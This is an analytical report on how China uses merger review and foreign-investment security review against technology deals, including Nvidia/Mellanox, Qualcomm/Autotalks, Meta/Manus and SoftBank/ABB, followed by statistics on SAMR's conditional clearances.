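| Private network interconnection equipment, such as InfiniBand | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

With these market shares, the merged company could make customers who needed Nvidia's chips buy its networking equipment too. SAMR also feared that the company would refuse to supply some customers, or make its products work badly with other companies' equipment. Nvidia might also see the plans that rival chip designers shared with Mellanox to make their products work with Mellanox's.

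Some customers were less worried about bundling. An executive at a cloud company told Caixin that both businesses were doing well enough without it, but expected the merger to weaken customers' position in price negotiations (*Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal*, 2020).

SAMR imposed seven conditions and published five of them. The companies had to:

- let customers buy the chips and the networking equipment separately, without penalising them in price, service or software functions
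- keep supplying both products to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms
- keep both products interoperable with other companies' products
- keep certain Mellanox communication software open source
- protect the confidential information of other chip and networking companies

The European Commission cleared the same merger without conditions on 19 December 2019, in the first phase of its review (European Commission, *Case M.9424*, 2019). SAMR had stronger grounds for concern about China, where Mellanox's share of private network equipment was about 25 percentage points higher than worldwide. This could explain the ban on bundling, but some of the details are harder to explain by market share.

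The supply condition lets customers buy and stockpile up to a year's worth of products. SAMR had never imposed such a term before, according to Akin Gump. A stockpile does little to protect customers from overcharging, but it helps them if supply suddenly stops. The firm's lawyers believe the term was partly meant to protect customers in case the United States tightened its export controls. They interpret the open-source condition similarly. Customers can keep using and changing open-source software even if its developer stops dealing with them.

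The information condition also went further than usual by requiring Nvidia to keep its chip staff and networking staff apart. Akin Gump's lawyers think this came close to making the networking business operate independently, without formally requiring it.

SAMR can monitor compliance itself or through a trustee. After six years, the companies may apply to have the conditions removed, and SAMR decides based on competition in the market at that time. According to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025), the companies must keep following the conditions until SAMR removes them.

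### A duty to supply and a ban on selling

The supply condition became hard to reconcile with American law in October 2022, when the Biden administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, including the H800. A year later the United States restricted those too, according to Fortune (2025).

The Trump administration has since loosened the controls in exchange for a share of the sales revenue. It licensed some Nvidia sales on condition that the company hand over 15%. In December 2025, it announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes.

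Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders a chip that Washington will not license. Nvidia would break American law by shipping it, and its managers could go to prison. If Nvidia refuses, it withholds a kind of product it promised SAMR it would keep supplying.

Whether the refusal breaks the promise depends on how the 2020 decision treats export controls. Detailed accounts of the published conditions by Akin Gump and Wallstreetcn mention no exception for sales that another country forbids, though SAMR could have put one in the two conditions it withheld. According to CBS News, Nvidia's filings to investors describe a duty to supply GPU accelerators under its agreement with China alongside a duty to follow "applicable U.S. export controls". Nvidia has a good defence if SAMR accepted the second duty as part of the 2020 decision, but SAMR does not have to agree if that duty is only Nvidia's description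 of its own position.

Without an explicit exception, the dispute is about what "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" means. Nvidia can say that refusing an illegal sale is reasonable and that it treats all its Chinese customers alike. SAMR can reply that Nvidia sells chips to Americans that it denies to Chinese customers, and that American law does not excuse Nvidia from a promise it made in China. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 supports that reply, because it forbids companies to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese organisations.

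The payments to the US government could cause a smaller dispute of the same kind. If Nvidia passed the 25% on to its Chinese customers, they would pay more than others for the same chip.

When the two duties conflict, Nvidia will almost certainly obey the United States, where it has its headquarters and senior managers. The supply condition therefore cannot get China a chip that Washington refuses to license, but it gives SAMR a legal basis for punishing Nvidia over the American government's decision. That risk adds to Nvidia's reasons to lobby against export controls, although lost sales were already a strong one.

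The right to stockpile was probably worth more to Chinese customers. If they saw a ban coming, they could legally buy a year's supply beforehand and keep using it afterwards.

It is also unclear how much Beijing still wants the chips. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. *Fortune* sets out the argument that Chinese companies' dependence on Nvidia gives Washington leverage over China, which would explain the regulator's instruction. On that view, a requirement that Nvidia keep selling to China partly serves American interests.

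### SAMR's investigation

On 9 December 2024, SAMR announced that it was investigating Nvidia for suspected violations of the Anti-Monopoly Law and the Mellanox conditions. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment a week earlier.

SAMR did not say which condition it meant. Wei Shilin, a Chinese competition-law specialist interviewed in *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查* (Ni, 2024), said that a monitoring trustee or SAMR's own checks may have revealed the problem. Wei added that promises about behaviour are hard to monitor in a high-technology company, so the company has considerable freedom in how it carries them out.

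SAMR announced on 15 September 2025 that Nvidia had violated the law and the 2020 decision, and that it would investigate further, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). The finding was preliminary, and SAMR again did not say which condition Nvidia had violated. American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025).

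Nvidia replied that it complied with the law in all respects and would cooperate with government agencies as they evaluated the effect of export controls. It said in later filings that the findings concerned its compliance with those controls (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*). If Nvidia is right, SAMR has found it in breach because it obeyed US law.

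Nvidia has an interest in describing the case this way, however, and SAMR has not confirmed its account. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips, and American and French competition authorities were already looking into its conduct when SAMR opened its case. Nvidia could have broken the Mellanox conditions in a way unrelated to export controls, for example by bundling chips with networking equipment.

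The timing at both stages fits a strategic explanation. But SAMR had spent months interviewing people and collecting legal opinions, according to sources cited in Israel Hayom's *Nvidia's Israel acquisition draws anger from China* (2025). SAMR may have had a genuine case and chosen a politically useful day to announce it.

Sources disagree about how much SAMR could fine Nvidia. Israel Hayom puts the fine at 1–10% of the company's sales in the previous year. Mondaq's *NVIDIA Antitrust Violation Finding in China Signals Rising Global Enforcement Risks* puts the ceiling at 10% of its sales in China. Those sales made up nearly 13% of Nvidia's revenue, so the maximum would be about 1.3% of total revenue. SAMR could also order Nvidia to change its business practices.

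Stan reported that SAMR had not published a final conclusion by 3 December 2026. The investigation had continued after the trade truce of November 2025, under which, according to the White House, China was to end its investigations of American chip companies. Nvidia had been able to apply for removal of the conditions since April 2026, but they remained in force. Nvidia would be in a weak position to request their removal while SAMR was investigating it for breaking them.

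### The promise about Israel

SAMR withheld two conditions when it published its decision in 2020. Akin Gump called this the first merger decision that SAMR or the Ministry of Commerce had published with redactions. The firm assumed that the reason was national security, because some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military connections. Akin Gump also mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that SAMR wanted the companies to keep their research and development separate.

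On 2 December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to two US House committees examining the company's dealings with China. The committees released the transcript five days later. According to *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Teter said Nvidia had agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel as part of securing China's approval. He believed Chinese regulators feared that a move to the United States could cut off Chinese customers. He also said Nvidia had already planned to keep the operations in Israel.

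The location matters because American export controls cover goods made in the United States but cover foreign goods only in some cases, such as when they contain enough controlled American parts or directly result from certain American technology. Networking equipment developed in Israel therefore had a better chance of avoiding these controls. An American semiconductor expert made this point to Caixin in April 2020, when customers were already worried that Mellanox's products would become subject to American restrictions. The promise probably protects China less today, because the United States has extended its controls to more foreign-made chips since 2022.

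John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that Nvidia had secretly promised the Chinese Communist Party "not to onshore critical technology", meaning not to bring it to America (Shalev, 2026, *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America*). When lawmakers asked Teter about "confidential" clauses, he objected to the word and called them "non-public". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee the same thing the next day.

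SAMR, China's competition authority, announced in 2020 that the purchase was subject to seven conditions, two of them confidential. Anyone could therefore know that Nvidia had made promises it was not disclosing, but not what they were. Nvidia made these promises during a merger review, but the authority conducting it works under the Chinese Communist Party's leadership.

More importantly, Teter and Moolenaar differ on the scope of the promise. Teter spoke of engineering operations and staff, while Moolenaar referred to "critical technology", which could also include patents, designs and manufacturing. Trade experts cited by CBS News took it to mean that Nvidia would not move production. Neither Nvidia nor SAMR has published the exact wording of the condition, which would settle the question.

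The Associated Press describes the concession as redacted in documents, which suggests that it was one of the two withheld conditions. Reuters could not establish this before the transcript came out. If the concession was one of the two, it remains in force until SAMR removes it, and the other withheld condition is still unknown.

Teter's statement that Nvidia already planned to stay in Israel is plausible. Huang testified that Mellanox had 2,500 employees there when Nvidia bought it and that Nvidia now has about 7,000. A company that wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers would have had little reason to move them. However, both men were defending Nvidia six years later, and the growth in staff is consistent with Nvidia staying either by choice or because of its promise. Records of Nvidia's plans from before the negotiations with SAMR would be better evidence.

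Even if Teter is right, the promise mattered to SAMR because it turned Nvidia's plan into an obligation that Nvidia could no longer change on its own. If the American government had later asked Nvidia to move the work to the United States, Nvidia would have needed China's permission. In the bargaining model above, Nvidia would have given up almost nothing by making the promise in 2020, which explains why it would agree.

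### What Chinese companies bought

CBS News made a broader accusation on 7 December. Drawing on Chinese corporate and government filings, it reported that the agreement had helped state-controlled Chinese companies get around American export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips.

The filings show that companies with links to the Chinese state used Nvidia chips with Mellanox networking. Greattown, whose majority owner is a state-owned fund, disclosed in May 2024 that it had built a cluster of about 1,000 H800 chips. Hangjin Technology, which the Wuhan city government controls, signed a non-binding agreement in 2024 to use Nvidia's latest chips with Mellanox equipment for five years. Another filing describes a September 2023 deal worth at least $18 million for servers in Shanghai with hundreds of H800 chips. The servers arrived in November, just after the American ban on the H800 took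 effect.

The evidence that anyone broke the law is much weaker. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until late 2023, and according to CBS News the filings do not show when Greattown obtained its chips or how those in Shanghai entered the country. Nvidia says it has always complied with export regulations.

It is also hard to show that the agreement with SAMR caused these sales. Nvidia earned money in China and designed chips specifically for that market, so it would probably have made most of the legal sales without the agreement. Mellanox already had a large business in China before Nvidia bought it. The agreement could have mattered if Nvidia had been inclined to leave the market or favour customers elsewhere during a shortage, but the filings contain no evidence that it was.

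CBS News also reported that Nvidia did not tell investors about the agreement for more than three years. That is a fair criticism of Nvidia's disclosures, although SAMR published the supply condition in April 2020 and Akin Gump analysed it the following month.

Two former National Security Council officials told CBS News that such agreements are a problem whether or not any sale was illegal. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that a deal giving China leverage over Nvidia threatens American security. David Feith called for more scrutiny of what American companies privately promise Chinese regulators. In 2025, SAMR also withheld from the public one condition when it cleared Keysight's purchase of Spirent and another when it cleared Synopsys' purchase of Ansys.

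## Reviewing deals outside the filing rules: call-ins and investment security review

SAMR could impose conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox because both companies had large sales in China and had to file. But a large company can usually buy a start-up that has almost no sales without notifying anyone, even if the start-up owns technology that a whole industry wants. Governments can still review such deals if a competition authority calls in a merger below its filing threshold or a security office examines it as a foreign investment. China has used both powers against American technology companies, and in 2026 it used its security review to stop two large AI and robotics deals.

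### China's call-in power

SAMR can order companies to file a merger below the threshold if it has evidence that the deal restricts or may restrict competition. This matters most when a large company buys a small one, because the filing rules apply only if at least two of the companies have large sales in China. According to Caixin's *China Opens Antitrust Probe Into Qualcomm Over Israeli Chip Deal* (2025), Qualcomm earned $17.8 billion in China in its 2024 financial year, but it could buy a company with few Chinese customers without filing.

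Call-ins give a government more room to use merger review strategically than filing thresholds do, because thresholds apply to every company while officials choose which deals to call in. The law firm Linklaters' *Market power meets political muscle* reports that the vast majority of SAMR's call-ins concern technology and chips. But an authority that cared only about competition might choose the same industries, because a small technology company can be an important competitor long before it has much revenue.

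SAMR has also used the power in a case with no obvious link to foreign policy. Wei (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, describes SAMR's 2025 decision to prohibit the merger of two Chinese drug companies, Wuhan Yongtong and Huatai, and order them to undo it. It was SAMR's first prohibition after a call-in. Wuhan Yongtong controlled the supply of an active ingredient, and Huatai made the injection that contained it. After the merger, the price of the injection rose more than fourfold within a year. The companies had closed the deal in 2019, which shows that a deal below the filing threshold can remain at risk for years.

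That risk affects companies SAMR never calls in. Keysight and Spirent voluntarily filed their merger, which fell below the threshold, and had to accept conditions. Wei, a lawyer at JunHe, advises companies in sensitive industries to assess a deal's effect on competition in China even if they do little business there.

### Qualcomm and Autotalks

In May 2023, Qualcomm announced that it would buy Autotalks, an Israeli company. Both companies make chips that let cars exchange messages with other vehicles and road equipment to help prevent accidents.

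Western authorities had concerns about the deal too. Several European competition authorities, including the Dutch ACM, asked the European Commission to investigate. The ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, said Autotalks had low turnover but highly promising technology. In the United States, FTC staff worried the deal might harm competition in these chips. Britain's CMA opened its own inquiry in February 2024, according to its *Qualcomm Incorporated / Autotalks Ltd merger inquiry*.

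On 12 March 2024, SAMR sent Qualcomm a written order to file the deal and not to close it before approval. Qualcomm replied two days later that it was abandoning the purchase, and it gave the CMA the same assurance that month.

In June 2025, Qualcomm bought Autotalks after all. SAMR says the company neither filed the deal nor contacted the authority, according to China Daily's *China's top market regulator says probe into Qualcomm a routine law enforcement* (2025). SAMR also says it looked into the purchase after receiving new complaints, and that Qualcomm acknowledged the facts. On 10 October 2025, SAMR announced an investigation into whether Qualcomm had closed the deal illegally. Qualcomm's shares fell 7.3% that day, according to Caixin's *Qualcomm Faces China Antitrust Probe Over Unapproved Autotalks Deal* (2025).

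Qualcomm took the third option in the bargaining model above and closed without approval, which it had not done with NXP. It may have expected a small penalty, since SAMR's fines for failing to file have been low. But if SAMR finds that the deal may harm competition, it can fine Qualcomm up to 10% of its revenue, or about $3.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of about $38.7 billion. If SAMR counted only Chinese sales, which were 46% of that revenue, the maximum would be about $1.8 billion.

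SAMR called the investigation routine, and its legal case looks strong. SAMR had given Qualcomm a written order, and authorities in three other jurisdictions had looked into the same merger. Qualcomm might argue that the 2025 purchase was a new deal that the 2024 order did not cover, but it could easily have asked SAMR first.

The timing still looks political. Qualcomm had closed the deal four months before SAMR announced the case. The announcement came 25 days after SAMR's finding against Nvidia and a few weeks before China and the United States agreed on a trade truce. As with Nvidia, though, the timing does not prove that SAMR lacked a genuine case.

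### What the trade truce said about chip investigations

The truce of November 2025 appeared to end the cases against both Qualcomm and Nvidia. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would "terminate its various investigations targeting U.S. companies in the semiconductor supply chain", including antitrust investigations.

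Yet Wei wrote in 2026 that the Qualcomm investigation was still pending. Wei's chapter discusses a SAMR decision published in January 2026, so Wei was writing at least two months after the truce. SAMR's investigation of Nvidia was also still open in December 2026.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The White House document is an American summary of what China promised, and it gives no date for ending the investigations, though it does give dates for other terms, such as an American tariff cut on 10 November 2025. China may have made a vaguer promise than the summary suggests, or it may intend to close the cases later. SAMR may also have stopped working on them without formally closing them.

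An inactive but open case would suit Beijing because it would cause little friction during the truce, and SAMR could resume it quickly if the truce broke down. This is an inference from the absence of a decision, though, and a complicated investigation can take more than a year without any political reason.

If the American summary is accurate, China was willing to drop antitrust investigations in exchange for lower tariffs and other concessions. That is hard to reconcile with SAMR's description of the Qualcomm case as routine, though the investigations may still have had a legal basis.

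### Nvidia and Run:ai in the European Union

The European Union's filing rules can also miss acquisitions of small but important companies. In 2024, Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies share AI chips among many computing jobs. Run:ai had negligible revenue, so the deal met neither the EU's filing threshold nor Italy's.

Italy's competition authority can call in a deal below its filing threshold if the deal may pose concrete risks to competition. According to the Commission's announcement, carried by EU Reporter, Italy used that power to make Nvidia file a purchase for review, then asked the Commission to take over the case under Article 22 of the European merger regulation, which lets member states refer deals. The Commission accepted the case on 31 October 2024 and later cleared the purchase without conditions.

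Nvidia sued the Commission anyway, in January 2025. The dispute goes back to the American gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests. The Commission reviewed that merger at the request of member states that had no power to review it themselves. In September 2024, the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, ruled that the Commission could not accept such requests. According to the law firm Weil's *Catch me if you can*, Nvidia/Run:ai was the first referral the Commission accepted after the judgment.

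Nvidia argues that the Commission misinterpreted Article 22 and violated the Illumina judgment, according to the notice of its action on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. That argument is harder to make because Italy, unlike the countries in the Illumina case, had the power to review the deal. The main question is therefore whether a country can refer a merger that it could review only because its officials chose to call it in.

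At a hearing in March 2026, judges at the General Court, which hears such cases first, asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The question may be a bad sign for Nvidia, because if Italy's call-in was lawful, Nvidia will find it harder to argue that Italy had nothing to refer.

The court had not ruled by mid-June, when an Irish competition official, Geoffrey Gray, said that a defeat for the Commission would cause a "huge headache". Several national authorities might then review the same deal at different times. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) reports that Gray counted nine member states with call-in powers and another 12 due to get them. If Nvidia wins, buyers of start-ups could therefore face up to 21 national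 authorities instead of one in Brussels. The number would probably be much smaller in practice, because Gray said that almost all of the nine countries except Italy had called in only one merger.

Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of a small Israeli company, and China called in Qualcomm's purchase of another, but the two American chip companies had different ways to respond. Nvidia received a published decision and could sue over the European Commission's authority to review the deal, even after winning clearance. Qualcomm could in theory have filed in China and challenged an unfavourable decision in court, but it would have had little hope of winning.

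### The NDRC's security review

SAMR must connect a called-in merger to competition in China, but China's investment security review has no such requirement. The review applies to foreign investment in China that affects national security, under rules that took effect in 2021. It is run by an office in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's planning agency, and led jointly by the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce.

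According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), companies must file all foreign investments related to the military. In other important fields, such as information technology, energy, finance and "key technologies", they must file if the foreign investor would gain control. The rules define control broadly, so an investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the business's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

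The office has 15 business days to decide whether a review is needed. A general review can take another 30, and a special review another 60, for a total of 105 business days, or about five months. The office can extend the special review in special circumstances. It can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it, and it can order companies to reverse a deal they have already closed. Zhou compares the system with CFIUS, its American counterpart, which also has wide discretion.

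### Meta and Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Its Chinese founders developed much of its technology in China. In June 2025, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. It also shut down its Chinese operations and focused on customers abroad. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

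On 8 January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced an assessment of the Meta-Manus deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The NDRC's office prohibited the deal on 27 April and ordered the parties to withdraw. MLex's *China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026) describes this as apparently the first publicly disclosed case of China blocking a deal and ordering companies to unwind it under the 2021 rules.

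The office's one-sentence statement prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and gave no reasons. It did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. The law firm O'Melveny thinks the office chose the word "project" to emphasise that it was looking past the Singaporean company to the Chinese business behind it.

Outside observers have therefore had to infer the likely grounds. Zhou suggests that officials did not want an American company to acquire important Chinese AI technology, skilled staff and data connected to China. They may also have seen the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese regulation. If Manus's algorithms were on China's list of controlled technologies, the company would also have needed permission to transfer them to Meta.

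These explanations are plausible, but they don't show how much weight officials gave each one. Meta could perhaps have resolved the matter by excluding Chinese data from the deal if data was the main concern, but no condition would have satisfied officials who objected to any large American company owning Manus.

China had some ways to enforce the order even though Manus was in Singapore. Under the rules, companies that disobey face credit-related sanctions, which would probably do little to deter Meta. But The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) says Manus executives reportedly faced restrictions on leaving China during the review. If so, Chinese officials had leverage over the people Meta most wanted to hire, regardless of how much business Meta did in China.

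Meta responded that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026). Meta did not say whether it would obey the order.

Reversing the deal would be difficult. Meta had said that the two teams were already "deeply integrated", the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted. Meta could return the shares and delete the software, but its engineers would still know what they had learned from working with Manus. For AI companies whose main assets are ideas and people, an order to unwind a deal is much weaker than an order that stops it from closing, although an unwinding order may still deter future buyers.

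### SoftBank and ABB's robotics business

In October 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company, for $5.375 billion. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, described the purchase as part of its expansion into AI robotics.

ABB's robotics business had much stronger links to China than Manus did after its move. EconoTimes' *China Bars SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that China was the business's largest market and that the business employed about 12,700 people there. Its Chinese operations made more than 90% of the robots it sold to Chinese customers.

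On 5 November 2026, ABB announced that the NDRC's office had prohibited the acquisition in China. ABB, which had learned of the decision from SoftBank, gave no reason for it. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that officials feared data from the robots could leave China and help train AI models, including OpenAI's.

That concern has a technical basis. Developers can use records of how robots move and handle objects to train AI models that control other robots. Such data is scarcer than the text and images used to train chatbots, so a company with thousands of robots in factories would be a valuable source. The records could also reveal how those factories work. But the report relies on unnamed sources and does not establish that SoftBank planned to give OpenAI any data. SoftBank's investment in OpenAI would not by itself entitle OpenAI to ABB's records.

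Accounts also differ on how much of the deal China had blocked. ABB said the prohibition covered the acquisition in China, while the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities would block the full sale. China's rules cover investment in China, so the office has the clearest authority over ABB's Chinese subsidiaries. But a ban on buying those subsidiaries could still stop the full sale, because SoftBank had agreed to buy the whole business through one holding company and might not want the rest without the largest market.

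ABB said the companies were still talking and working on the transaction. One proposal is a carve-out, which would exclude the Chinese operations from the sale. If data was the real concern, this could largely solve the problem, provided the Chinese business kept its data separate. A carve-out would also weaken the NDRC office's legal basis for objecting to the sale of the remaining operations.

But separating the businesses would be expensive. Someone would have to decide who owned the shared designs and software, and whether the Chinese factories could keep supplying SoftBank's part of the business. SoftBank would presumably want a lower price, and ABB would have to either keep a business it had wanted to sell or find a buyer acceptable to China.

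### When China uses security review instead of merger review

The NDRC's office can consider harms that merger law covers poorly. To block SoftBank's purchase, SAMR would normally have had to explain how the change of owner reduced competition among robot makers or harmed their customers. Sending data abroad does not necessarily do either. SAMR included data protection in a condition in the Korean Air case, but a condition on a merger with other competition problems is easier to justify than a prohibition based on data alone. Meta's purchase of Manus would have raised a similar difficulty, because Manus was a small company with many competitors and had already withdrawn from the Chinese market.

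Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that Beijing chose security review over antitrust law and export controls. The political drawback of an openly security-based decision is that China cannot present it as neutral competition enforcement. But the office does not have to produce market shares or a theory of harm that lawyers in other countries can challenge.

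Outsiders therefore learn less about the decision. SAMR's Mellanox decision included market shares, so analysts could ask whether the conditions matched the problem, but the Manus prohibition was a single sentence. Analysts cannot tell from it whether officials identified a specific security risk or simply wanted to keep a promising company Chinese, and future buyers cannot tell what they would have to change to get approval.

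The main limit on security review is that sales to Chinese customers alone do not bring a deal within its scope. The NDRC's office needs something closer to a Chinese business, such as a subsidiary, a factory, or technology and staff that still have strong links to the country. It would have much weaker grounds for reviewing one American AI developer's purchase of another if neither had operations, data or founders connected to China.

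The two cases of 2026 show that limit is looser than it appears. SoftBank and ABB are both foreign, but ABB's Chinese subsidiaries brought their deal within officials' reach. Manus had moved its headquarters and closed its Chinese operations, but its deal was still within reach. Zhou concludes that officials will look at where a company's technology, people and data came from, whatever its legal address. No published rule sets how long those links count. A founder who left China ten years ago and built a company entirely abroad should be safer than Manus, but the one-sentence order offers little assurance of that.

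China has mostly used conditions in merger reviews to secure access to foreign technology. In the two security reviews of 2026, it was trying to keep technology, staff or data from leaving. Chinese AI founders who want American money have had a reason to move abroad since January 2025, when American rules began restricting some US investment in Chinese AI companies. But after the Manus decision, they cannot assume that moving will let them sell to an American buyer.

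Reports in July 2026 described Chinese plans to stop foreign buyers from acquiring AI start-ups. The effect would depend largely on which companies the government treated as Chinese. A rule limited to companies registered in China would encourage founders to register abroad from the start. A rule based on the founders' origins could also cover their companies in Singapore or California.

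## What the statistics show about strategic use in China

The Chinese merger cases described so far are the best known, several of them because they looked political. A fair test of strategic use has to include the hundreds of other mergers that SAMR decides every year. If strategic use is common, the full record should contain signs of it, such as conditions imposed unusually often on technology deals or foreign companies.

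### How often China intervenes

Between 2008 and 2020, China cleared 98% of the mergers it reviewed without conditions, according to *A Reflection on China's Merger Reviews* by Wang, Huang and colleagues. It imposed conditions on 48 mergers and blocked two, or about four interventions a year. *China Merger Control*, by Monaghan, Ren and Wang (2025), counts 5,781 reviews by the end of 2023, with 61 conditional clearances and three prohibitions, an intervention rate of about 1.1%.

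The rate has stayed at or below that level since. The latest totals in the table come from Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2026) and MLex's *Chinese market regulator clears 283 mergers in first half of 2026* (2026), and most of the review times come from Fangda Partners. The review times start from the day SAMR accepted the filing as complete.

| Period | Reviews completed | Cleared with conditions | Prohibited | Average review of conditional cases |
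|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 797 | 4 | 0 | 363 days |
| 2024 | 643 | 1 | 0 | 475 days |
| 2025 | 706 | 5 | 1 | 395 days (four of the five cases) |
| First half of 2026 | 298 | 2 | 1 | 251 days (one of the two cases) |

In *2025: The Year Chinese Merger Control Came Back!*, Adrian Emch, a competition lawyer in Shanghai, interprets these numbers as a change of approach. Emch writes that China's leaders told officials to go easy on business after the pandemic, and that SAMR became stricter again in June 2025.

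There are too few adverse decisions to establish strategic use. If they came at random, at the earlier average of four a year, about one year in five would have six or more, and about one in eleven would have one or none. The companies in the five conditional cases of 2025 had filed between August 2023 and November 2024, so the cluster partly reflects when SAMR finished old cases.

The decisions of 2026 look less geopolitical. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 lists the three adverse decisions from the first half of the year in *市场监管总局：上半年累计审结经营者集中案件298起* (2026). SAMR imposed conditions on American Axle's purchase of the British car-parts maker Dowlais and on Tencent's purchase of the audio platform Ximalaya. It prohibited a joint venture of bottled-gas suppliers in Foshan. In October, the same outlet reported that SAMR had imposed conditions on a merger of two companies that sell advertising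 in lifts. Three of these four cases involved only Chinese companies, and none involved chips.

### Which reviews take longest

China's merger reviews took an average of 19.8 days in 2021–2025, according to gmt8press' *China has concluded a total of 3667 cases of operators' concentration* (2026). Conditional approvals take far longer, and their average rose from 276 days in 2016–2020 to 364 days in 2022.

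Even these figures leave out the wait before SAMR accepts a filing. Fangda Partners' lawyers suggest that conditional cases below the filing threshold may move faster, since the two in 2025, Synopsys/Ansys and Keysight/Spirent, took only 221 and 223 days. The 221 days exclude the 148 days that Synopsys and Ansys waited for SAMR to accept their filing.

Long reviews do not consistently coincide with political tension. The longest in 2025 took 631 days and concerned the Japanese air cargo carriers ANA and Nippon Cargo. Based on dates published by Xinhua, Tencent's purchase of Ximalaya waited 84 days for acceptance, and SAMR then reviewed it for 251 days, longer than it spent on Synopsys and Ansys after acceptance. Between 2016 and 2020, conditional approvals took an average of 230 days for chip deals and 293 days for deals in other industries.

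The 57-day pause in the Synopsys review was also fairly ordinary. Emch finds that SAMR has stopped the clock in about 80% of adverse decisions since 2022, and that about half of those pauses lasted more than six months.

### The argument that the concern is overstated

Monaghan and colleagues think outsiders exaggerate the role of politics. In their view, the record does not show that reviews are always slow, that politics always influences them, or that conditions always reflect industrial policy. American technology companies can get approval, sometimes without a long review. The authors also give a non-political reason for delays, which is that SAMR has about 20 people reviewing mergers, while the European Commission has 117 for about half as many cases.

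The difference in staffing is probably smaller than it looks, because since 2022 SAMR has passed simple cases to five of its local branches, which leaves its central staff more time for difficult ones. Still, a shortage of staff could explain some of the months that companies wait for SAMR to accept a filing.

The low intervention rate is good evidence that China does not obstruct foreign mergers in general, but much weaker evidence that it does not obstruct selected mergers for strategic reasons. A government could interfere strategically in five mergers a year and leave more than 99% alone. Many filings also concern deals that no government would bother to obstruct, such as the purchase of a company with no business in China. Of the 2,147 mergers China decided between 2016 and 2020, 1,611 went through the simple procedure. If all 22 conditional clearances came from the other 536, China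 imposed conditions on about 4% of them.

Elizabeth Wang, who also co-wrote the 2025 article, and her colleagues report that China imposed conditions on 6 of 72 chip mergers in those five years, or 8.3%, compared with 1% of all mergers. They report that SAMR explains this by saying that chip markets are highly concentrated and hard to enter, and that many chip mergers create a risk of bundling. The customers at risk include Chinese electronics makers.

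The same figures allow a rough check of that explanation. Mergers qualify for the simple procedure partly because the companies involved have low market shares, and 45% of chip mergers qualified, compared with 75% of all mergers. Under the normal procedure, SAMR imposed conditions on about 15% of chip deals (6 of 40) and 3% of other deals (16 of 496). Chip deals were almost 11 times as likely as others to receive conditions overall, but less than five times as likely within the normal procedure. Market structure therefore seems to explain much of the gap. The remainder could reflect strategic aims, or differences in market share among mergers under the normal procedure.

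### The study of technology deals

Paknia's undergraduate honors thesis in accounting, *China SAMR's Review Process in Cross-Border Technology M&A* (2026), tests for strategic use more directly. It examines how much discretion the rules give SAMR, checks whether technology deals are overrepresented among its adverse decisions since 2018, and follows the Synopsys/Ansys review as a case study. Technology and semiconductor deals appear among the conditional approvals at 2.5 times their expected rate. The result is significant at the 1% level, meaning that if SAMR were no more likely to impose conditions on technology deals than on others, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 times.

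Suppose an authority reviews 1,000 mergers, 200 of them in technology, and imposes conditions on 20. If it chose the 20 at random, about 4 would be technology mergers. At 2.5 times the expected rate, there would be 10, and random selection would produce 10 or more only about once in 400 times. If the authority imposed conditions on only 10 mergers, the same ratio would mean 5 technology mergers where 2 were expected. Random selection would produce 5 or more about once in 30 times, so the result would not be significant at the 1% level. Sample size matters here because China imposed conditions on at most 35 mergers from 2018 to the end of 2025.

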